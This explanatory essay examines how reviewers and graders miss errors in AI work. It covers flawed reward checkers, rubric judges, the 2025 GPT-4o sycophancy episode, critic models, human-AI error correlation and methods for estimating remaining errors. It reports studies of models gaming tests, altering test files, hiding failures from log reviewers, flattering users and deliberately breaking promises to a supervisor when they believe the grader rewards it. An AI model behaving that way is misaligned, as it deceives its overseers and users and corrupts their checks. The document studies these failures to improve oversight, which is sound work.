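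On tasks where a check before training had found such gaps, 46% of the programs that earned a reward failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Zhang's audit found that, across all tasks, about half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were truly wrong, and most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set. The overall share of such programs did not grow during training. On new tasks, the two groups ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

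This is what the formula predicts when right and wrong answers earn the same reward. The models were already producing the wrong outputs that the weak tests accepted before training, so training reinforced errors they already made. Still, in about 12% of the groups of attempts where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so only errors were rewarded. Zhang trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for only 400 steps, so a longer run or a more capable model could behave differently.

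The flaw did much more damage in Egashira, Vero and colleagues' *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). The researchers trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built faults into a perfect checker. When the checker made mistakes at random, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models soon learned to give approximate answers and stopped improving.

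When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and stopped improving too early, although their arithmetic was mostly sound. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, and the models learned to write something that looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up result.

The simple formula can mislead, as the second case shows, because it treats every answer separately. Under the formula, a wrong answer that earns full marks has no advantage over a right one that also earns them. But a model learns habits that affect many answers at once. If answers in the style of a program always earn full marks and other answers earn them only when right, the style earns more reward on average. The model then adopts the style, including the invented results that come with it.

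The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes occurred. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) similarly concludes from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. An average false acceptance rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the effects of training.

### Training on a checklist

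Most writing can't be checked with automated tests, so developers increasingly have a judge model mark answers against a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers. The researchers counted credit the training judge had given as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

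With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's scores kept rising after the other models' scores had levelled off. With the strong judge, the share showed no upward trend, but 15 to 28% of new credits were still wrong.

The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, did not state the required claim, or only mentioned the right topic. The strong judge made these mistakes about one-seventh as often, in nearly the same proportions.

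Even the strong judge could grade only what was on the checklist. Judges with the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This resembles the loss of unmentioned qualities in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A longer answer can mention more of the items on the checklist, but it also has more room for false claims.

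*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split with satisfaction ratings. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, a 48% increase. On one of the study's benchmarks, the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled people with true statements, which is called paltering.

### When reviewers see only part of what happened

Even a reviewer with unlimited time and perfect judgment can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the reviewer reads the log, but the assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

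The table uses made-up values. It assumes that when the log shows nothing, the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value the reviewer assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation failed openly | −5 | An error message | −5 |
| The installation failed and the assistant hid it | −6 | Nothing | −1.2 |
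| The assistant never tried | 0 | Nothing | −1.2 |

Hiding the failure is the worst outcome for the user, who has a broken installation and no message explaining it. But the reviewer rates a hidden failure well above a visible one, so training on these ratings makes the assistant more likely to hide errors. Hiding would keep getting higher ratings unless the reviewer believed that more than 83% of silent logs hid a failure.

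Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the reviewer overrates the assistant's work more than before and the assistant scores better as a result. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

The opposite problem is overjustification, where the assistant does worse work to show the reviewer what it has done. In their second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the reviewer is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the reviewer would prefer not to read. An AI system that filled half of the one-page memo with an account of its checks would be doing the same.

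They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, provided that the same events always produce the same view. A behaviour's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overrating minus its average underrating. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so this difference must grow. That means overrating has increased, which is deceptive inflation, or underrating has decreased while the work has got worse, which is overjustification, or both.

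The problem would disappear if the reviewer knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave, because they would then value a silent log correctly on average, but no real reviewer knows this. A more practical remedy is to give the training system a description of what the reviewer can see and what they are likely to assume about the rest. In four small simulations, this led to the best behaviour in three cases where ordinary RLHF had failed.

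It can't always work, because ratings can't distinguish two events that look identical. Lang and colleagues also suggest having people inspect everything in some cases, despite the higher cost, and finding ways to question the model about what it did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

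OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI already trained on several rewards, and the main one had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward.

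The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with tone and style. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good results from the user trial and released the update.

User approval therefore counted twice, in the training reward and as a reason to release the model. The user trial was a weak check on the training because people who like flattery will approve of it in both. The testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against a description of how it should behave. OpenAI later said that releasing the model was the wrong decision, and that it would give testers' judgments more weight and block a release over problems like this even when user trials look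 good.

In this first-hand account, OpenAI admits a mistake, but it called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up reward. Users' memory settings and the other changes may also have contributed to the sycophancy. The episode shows that approval can mislead developers at a large company during both training and testing, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from that one reward.

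### Models that side with the grader

Selection by approval can also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and supplying it. Such a model would behave exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what models believed about their grader and checking whether their behaviour changed to match, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

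The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, rather than stating the grader's wishes in a prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

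Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A reviewer who saw only the 9% result would have approved of the late version. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead because the tests would otherwise fail.

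The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, and both early copies broke the promise less often than the early version had before reading them. The gap between the percentages for the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. That gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, and it changed similarly in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

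Højmark and colleagues repeated the method with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Training made little difference when two of those three conflicted with each other, so the models had not merely become more suggestible.

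These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the released o3 did go through safety training. The grader was also a program, so extending the results to human approval is an inference. The inference is plausible because working out what the grader rewards is just as useful when the grader is a person. If it holds, an error's detection probability d would no longer be independent of the reviewer's habits, since the model would avoid errors where it predicts a check, and training would do less to discourage them elsewhere.

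Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that another group had trained on programming tasks until it learned to alter the test files. On short tasks, its choice of style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, went from 2 points to 15 after similar training. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so both models had learned something broader than how to alter them.

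## What critics and second reviewers change

A second reviewer can catch some of the errors that the first would miss however often they reread the draft. The transport officer could show the memo to a colleague or ask a critic to list its faults. A critic that can search the ministry's publications would probably expose the invented evaluation, and it might also flag the list of six cities as incomplete. But without the population register, it would have no reason to question the figure of 40,000, and neither would a colleague who had read the same newspaper article as the officer. The approved memo would be better, but it would still contain the error that both checkers missed.

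### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers have detection probabilities d₁ and d₂ for an error. If their misses are independent, the error escapes both with probability

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂).

Two checkers who each miss 40% of errors would then let only 16% through between them. But if they tend to miss the same errors, the probability is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + C,

where C is the covariance of their misses, meaning how much more often they miss an error together than independence would predict. When both miss the same share m of errors, C equals c × m(1 − m), where c is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

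| Correlation c | Errors that escape both checkers, if each misses 40% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.41 | 26% |
| 0.60 | 30% |
| 1 | 40% |

The two middle correlations come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which measured 0.41 between the errors of people and of AI models on the same questions, and 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. At 0.60, the second checker removes only a quarter of the errors the first one missed, compared with 60% if their errors were uncorrelated.

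Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never talk to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the thirty-error draft, the first reviewer has a d of 0.6, 0.2 or 0.02, depending on the kind of error. The table adds a second reviewer with either the same strengths or the opposite ones. If the strengths are opposite, errors with d = 0.02 for the first reviewer have d = 0.6 for the second. The reviser fixes everything either reviewer raises.

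| Reviewers | Errors left after one round | After four rounds | Of these, errors with d = 0.02 for the first reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first alone | 21.8 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| Two with the same strengths | 17.6 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Two with opposite strengths | 14.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

A second reviewer with the same strengths as the first helps exactly as much as another look by the first reviewer would. A second reviewer with the opposite strengths is no better at finding errors on average, but removes almost all errors of the kind the first reviewer rarely notices. Most of the remaining errors are of the middle kind, which neither reviewer is good at finding.

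The formula also assumes that the first reviewer works as carefully with a critic as without one, which may not be true. Suppose a draft has 100 errors that a critic catches 80% of the time and 100 that it never catches, and the officer catches 20% of both kinds. Working alone, the officer leaves 80 of each kind after one round. If adding the critic halves the officer's detection rate, 18 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain. The total falls from 160 errors to 108, but the officer misses 10 more of the errors that only a person could have caught.

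### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models on criticisms that people had written, then tested whether the models' criticisms helped people find faults in short summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more faults. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had planted to mislead the reader, and people with the models' help also found these flaws 50% more often. So a critic can raise d even for errors designed to look right.

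In one example from the data, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and a critic pointed out that the kingdom belonged to a video game. The story mentioned "Minecraft Steve", but a reader who didn't know the game could easily have missed the mistake.

People who had the model's help reported 50% more faults than people who didn't, and most of those faults came from the model's list. The aided people used about as many of the model's criticisms as unaided people found for themselves, so they must have contributed roughly half as many of their own. They may have searched less, or the model may have listed faults they would have found anyway. Either way, counting the criticisms people accept from a critic overstates how much the critic adds.

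Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model recognises that an answer has a flaw with how well the same model states what the flaw is. They measured recognition by the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer had any flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the researchers found no clear trend of the gap between recognising flaws and stating them getting smaller. The models apparently still had relevant knowledge that they didn't put into words.

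A reviewer who reads only the list of faults doesn't get that knowledge, so it would make sense to also ask the critic how likely the draft is to contain an error. If the officer's critic lists no errors but gives a 70% chance of a serious one, the empty list is no reason to approve the memo.

Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It helped individual reviewers, but, as Shi and colleagues point out, a person working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The person mainly helped by rejecting some of these, so the team made fewer false reports than the critic alone.

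Screening out a critic's false objections matters in an approval loop because the reviser acts on what the reviewer passes on. Suppose a draft makes 100 statements and 10 are wrong. A critic catches 7 of the errors but also objects to 9 of the 90 correct statements. If the reviewer forwards all 16 objections and the reviser changes every statement they target, the 7 errors are fixed but the 9 correct statements become wrong. With the 3 errors the critic missed, the draft now has 12. If the reviewer first discards 6 of the 9 false objections, the draft ends with 6 errors.

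### What happened when people saw a model's answers

Shi and colleagues ran the largest recent test of this kind of help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

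Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. In a third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Human accuracy overall | Human accuracy where the model was wrong | Questions that both got wrong |
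|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 36.7% | 22% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 28% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 36.2% | 23% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 29% |

The last column is derived from the published figures. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better when the model was right (by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini) and worse when it was wrong. The same figures imply that the correlation between human errors and the model's errors rose from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. After seeing a model's answers, people were about as likely to share its mistakes as a second model would have been.

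Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception. Gemini's smaller questions were meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on one set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in the answers to 96% of them, leaving people little to do except review its answers.

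In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after several insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but denied acting on them directly. According to the answer key, the message was not deceptive because it disclosed the role of the tips. All three people who worked alone agreed, but all three who saw Sonnet's candidates called the message deceptive. The second group was less confident on average, so they apparently had doubts but deferred to the model.

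The comparison is observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Different kinds of people may therefore have ended up in each condition. On some factual questions, the comparison models had web search and the helping models didn't, which probably explains part of a 26-point drop with Sonnet's candidates. The researchers chose questions that models often get wrong, so error rates should be lower in ordinary work.

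A list of candidate answers can also give the reviewer a reason to trust a wrong draft, if it repeats the draft's answer, whereas a list of faults gives a reason to doubt it. The result is therefore most relevant when the officer asks an AI system "is this right?" and reads its answer before forming a view.

Independent checking could raise accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78%, if someone could always choose the right answer whenever either Sonnet or people working alone had it. These people were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. A less accurate second reviewer can therefore be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the model it is checking.

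Choosing between the human's answer and the model's is hard. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for doing it automatically, mostly by how confident each was. Confidence is a poor guide when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the average result was 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate of the two.

A reviewer in an approval loop can protect their independence by writing down their own objections before reading the critic's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing a similar order, citing earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. For the memo, that would mean giving the officer the page from the population register and letting them notice the figure of 31,000 themselves.

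### AI review of mathematics papers

A mathematical theorem is a good test for a critic because a single counterexample disproves it. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from preprints and searched for counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

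| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A gap in the wording, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had started running an AI check before posting and fixing what it found. Colleagues had told Gehrunger that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. If that is the cause, AI review is removing real errors on a large scale, including errors the authors had missed.

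Only two of the 137 papers (1.5%) had serious errors. At the earlier rate, about eight would have, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But with so few cases, the true rate could easily be two or three times higher than 1.5%. The drop in errors with a simple repair is more certain, because 22 papers had them, compared with about 42 expected at the earlier rate.

A before-and-after comparison also can't show what caused the change, and nobody recorded which authors had used an AI check. Gehrunger suggests that more of the recent papers may contain AI-written arguments, whose errors may be harder for a model to detect. Some of the improvement would then be an increase in correlated misses.

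Even if the authors' checks explain the whole change, the study would overstate how much they helped. Suppose 10 papers in 100 have a serious error, and current models can find 6 of them. If every author runs such a model and fixes the errors it finds, a second run will find nothing, although 4 papers are still wrong. The measured error rate would fall by 100%, but the true rate by only 60%. Judging a draft by the reviewer who approved it has the same problem. A search for counterexamples also can't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists.

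Models can find faulty proofs when asked to check them. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found an error in the proof of a theorem. The error was in a part of the paper that Castillo-Ramirez had long suspected but never settled.

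Five correct flags out of five suggest that false alarms were rare, but they don't show how many errors the AI missed in the other papers. Measuring misses requires papers whose errors are already known. The economist Alexis Akira Toda tested models on four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), none of the models located a true error without substantial human guidance. The best of them, ChatGPT Pro, did sometimes construct counterexamples and corrected proofs.

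The two results are compatible, since a critic can be right whenever it objects and still object too rarely. Toda's test used only four papers and was published in June 2026, before the latest models came out. Toda concluded that a competent person with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that AI can't yet refute economic theory on its own. That fits Castillo-Ramirez's experience, in which the person chose which papers to check and verified every flag.

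AI-written mathematics needs this kind of checking too. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three for errors within a day. More may contain errors, because experts can't read hundreds of papers in one day.

### Revising to satisfy an automated reviewer

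A critic changes a draft only through the revisions that follow, and those revisions can satisfy the critic without fixing what was wrong. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Science or Slop?* on 390 AI-generated scientific papers, each matched with a human-written one on a similar topic. They measured six faults in how the parts of a paper connect, including sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section, citations that the paper doesn't relate to any other work, and key claims that come before any support for them.

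An AI editor, Claude Haiku 4.5, revised each paper three times under different arrangements. The table shows how far the scores on three of the six measures were from the average for the matched human papers, in percentage points. A positive number means more faults than in the human papers. The last column adds up the distances for all six, ignoring their signs.

| Revision | Repeated sentences | Isolated citations | Claims before their support | Total distance |
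|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +39.9 | +28.9 | +20.0 | 178.0 |
| General feedback from an automated reviewer | +21.3 | +29.0 | +20.0 | 148.0 |
| A list of the measured faults and their locations | −40.0 | −41.1 | +20.0 | 230.7 |
| The same list, with a check of every change | +10.0 | +8.5 | +4.8 | 51.9 |

Three rounds with an automated reviewer removed almost half of the excess repetition but left the other two faults unchanged. A reviewer can see repetition on the page but has to follow the argument to notice that a claim lacks support. Oh and colleagues separately tested two automated reviewers, and neither was good at telling these papers from human ones. The better one rated the human paper higher in 68.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Both ran on fairly small models, so reviewers that use current models may do better.

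Telling the editor exactly which faults to remove made things worse. The fault scores for repetition and citations fell well below those of human papers, but often because the editor had removed only the evidence of a fault. In one passage, it deleted a repeated sentence and lost four citations with it. In another case, the paper never mentioned one of its tables, and the editor filled the conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures. The score improved, but most of the pointers supported no claim. This is reward hacking again, although the editor was neither trained on the score nor shown it.

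The last arrangement added a second model that compared each change with the original paper, the experiment's results and the code, and reversed any change these sources didn't support. The editor now referred to the unmentioned table once, in the sentence whose claim the table supports. Revisions broke a basic safeguard, such as keeping the original numbers and citations, in 23% of rounds without this check and in none with the full system.

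Oh and colleagues designed both the measures and the winning system. The system had an advantage on two of the six measures because it could edit figures, which the other arrangements could not, and because it got half credit for admitting that a paper had no concrete examples. Without those two measures, its remaining distance from human papers is still 59% smaller than that of the best ordinary revision. None of the six measures tests whether a paper's results are true, so a paper that resembles human papers on all of them can still be wrong.

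The second model probably helped because it had something to check against. An automated reviewer that reads only the paper has to judge whether a claim sounds supported, whereas one with the experiment's output can check whether it is. Similarly, a critic that reads only the officer's memo can say that the argument about six cities seems weak, but it could name the missing cities if it also had a list of every city that has tried free youth fares.

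### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

A proof checker used as a second reviewer catches every invalid step, but someone still has to check that the theorem it proved is the intended one.

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI translations of mathematics and computer science papers into Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean has checked the proofs, but Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers. This remaining task is large, since an outside count found 27,939 papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*.

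A small difference in translation can make a true theorem false. On paper, subtracting a number and adding it back always returns the number you started with. In Lean, if the translator uses natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero. Then 2 − 3 is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. A checker would correctly refute the formal statement, even though the paper contained no mistake.

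This is one reason to be careful with the project's apparent discoveries. 新智元's Chinese-language article *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 of the records are labeled as having a refuted key claim. According to the project's documentation, a mismatch doesn't prove an error in the paper, since it may come from an unstated assumption, a convention or a faulty translation. AI agents have reviewed the records, but the labels show that nobody has yet contacted some of the papers' authors.

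The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because the proof still goes through. A translation may add an assumption that no object can satisfy, which makes the theorem true but empty. For example, it is easy to prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) argues that the reported success rates of AI theorem provers mix up these problems. Its audit separately checks whether a proof is genuine, whether its statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is empty. One test searches for a counterexample to the formal statement.

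A proof can also depend on results that nobody has proved in Lean. Formal Papers adds some known theorems as axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, and records which papers rely on them. If the AI has stated one of these theorems wrongly, every proof that uses it may be worthless, even though each later step is valid.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built a test from 68 unsolved problems stated formally in Lean. It took 50 statements from an existing Google collection and had AI write the other 18. Those 18 were fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI still warned that they might contain errors.

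Even so, a proof checker leaves the reviewer much less to check. A proof may run to hundreds of pages, but its main statement and the definitions behind it are usually far shorter. The reviewer can concentrate on these and test them on simple cases where the answer is already known.

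## How to estimate what is left after approval

A councillor cannot reliably tell how many errors the approved memo contains from the number of objections the officer raised, the officer's confidence, or whether anyone complains later.

A long list of objections may mean the draft was bad or the reviewer was good. Some software companies compare the number of defects found with their historical average, but this works only if their documents all start out about equally bad. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) also warns that if a company sets a minimum number of defects to find, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to pass.

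A falling number of objections can also be misleading. *Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a rule that ends software testing when the curve of total bugs found flattens sharply. In the thirty-error draft, the reviewer finds 8.2 errors in the first round and only 1.2 in the fifth, but more than 12 remain after that.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers' confidence indicates how many errors remain. Programmers who missed a silent defect were usually confident in their solution, but reviewers can judge better when asked what percentage of the defects they found. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) reports a study in which 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom searched programs containing 8 to 11 known defects, then estimated that percentage. The total number of defects implied by their estimates had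 a median error of zero, and the middle half of the estimates were between 25% too low and 21% too high.

That is impressive, but a small error in estimating the total can mean a large error in estimating what remains. If an engineer finds 6 of 10 defects, 4 remain, but an estimate within those limits could put the number anywhere from 1.5 to 6. The defects were also typical of those that testing catches, so the result may not hold for blind spots. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule may exaggerate its estimate. It is still better to ask the officer "What share of the errors do you think you found?" than "Are you happy with it?"

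Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and bother to report it. In the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, a monitor that relied on complaints and corrections would have caught only 12% of the failures. Complaint rates also depend on how fluent users are with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. A product could therefore get more complaints because its users had become more skilled, even if its answers were no worse.

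### Planting errors

To measure how much a reviewer misses, someone else can put known errors into a draft and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches s of S planted errors and also finds n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

n × S/s.

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors and finds 12 real ones. The catch rate is 80%, so the draft probably had 15 real errors, of which 3 remain. But the reviewer would get the same results if the draft had 40 real errors that were harder to catch and the reviewer found only 30% of them, which would leave 28.

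Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. According to Briand and colleagues, later researchers objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the models caught nearly all of it. A harder set of 100 errors included deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a paper's main measure was calculated. Of the 100, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

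The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be unreported. The test would not have revealed this weakness if Litvak had only inserted mistakes.

The detection rate also depends on the size of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers changed some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then checked the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the two-point changes, 41% of the three-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes. An experimenter could therefore report any of these as the detection rate by choosing which size of error to plant.

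Reusing errors from past work makes the test more realistic, though it still leaves out errors that nobody has found. Reporting a separate catch rate for each kind of error also helps. For the memo, a colleague could change a population figure, invent a reference, weaken an inference and delete a cost. Those four errors would show more about the review than twenty misspellings. The colleague has to keep a list of the planted errors so that none reaches the council.

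Small tests are imprecise even when the errors are realistic. Catching 16 of 20 errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 56% to 94%. Planted errors also can't measure false alarms. To measure those, *To Err Is Human* (2025) had people verify the problems an AI checker reported in a random sample of 60 flagged papers. It also tested the checker on 90 planted mistakes.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

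Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many of the next catch have marks. For a draft, two reviewers look for errors separately and then compare their lists.

Suppose that the draft has N errors, the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ of them, and m errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found a share m/n₁ of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the errors, then n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

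N = n₁ × n₂/m.

For example, if two reviewers find 20 errors each and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 30 different errors, so 10 should remain.

This works if all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that, for both reviewers, a draft has 50 easy errors with d = 0.8 and 50 hard ones with d = 0.05. The table shows the average results.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
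|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Found by both | 32 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 4.9 | 52.9 |

Each reviewer finds 42.5 errors on average, and both find 32.1 of the same ones, so the estimated total is 42.5 × 42.5/32.1, or about 56. Together they have found about 53 different errors, so about 3 seem to remain, but the true number is 47. The overlap comes almost entirely from the easy errors, so its large size is misleading as evidence of thorough work. Another hundred errors that neither reviewer could see would leave the estimate at 56, because none of the three numbers in the formula would change.

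For two equally skilled reviewers, the formula gives on average about

N × (average d)²/(average of d²).

The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average unless every error has the same d, so variation in difficulty always lowers the estimate. The estimate is therefore least accurate after several rounds of revision have left a few easy errors among many hard ones.

Other problems raise the estimate. Reviewers with opposite strengths find few of the same errors, which makes m small. Counting one error as two because the reviewers describe it differently also makes m smaller. Reviewers who discuss the draft beforehand usually find more of the same errors, which lowers the estimate.

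Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections by NASA software professionals. The documents had 15 to 29 known defects, which the writers had made while drafting or which were found later in development. The researchers grouped the individual results into teams of different sizes and tried several versions of the formula.

With two inspectors, the median estimates from three of the main versions were 36%, 45% and 52% too low. The 45% figure came from the version closest to the simple formula. None of the versions was accurate enough to be useful with fewer than four inspectors. For four or five, the team recommended a version that allows for differences in difficulty. Its median error was small, but individual estimates could still be far off.

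Two-person estimates are usually too low. Multiplying them all by a fixed factor brought the median close to the truth but made the estimates vary much more, so for some documents they were then far too high.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, though a correction based on past experience helped. Most teams that write memos with AI won't have four independent reviewers, so they should usually treat the estimate as a rough minimum. Even so, when reviewers find few of the same errors, many more probably remain.

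Using an AI system as one of the reviewers doesn't remove the bias, because people and models tend to miss some of the same errors. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and models searching for relevant studies. Of the 316 studies confirmed as relevant, seven each appeared in only one set, which was always a human one. The comparison could not show how many relevant studies were missing from all nine sets.

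### Auditing approved work

A deep audit is a second check of a random sample of approved work, done by someone who can check it better than the original reviewer. The auditor may have more time, different knowledge, or information about what happened afterwards. For example, the city could pick 100 of last year's memos at random and pay someone to open every reference, look up every figure and compare the forecasts with the results.

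If the auditor finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. When a share p of all memos is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen memos are all right is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval that starts at zero:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

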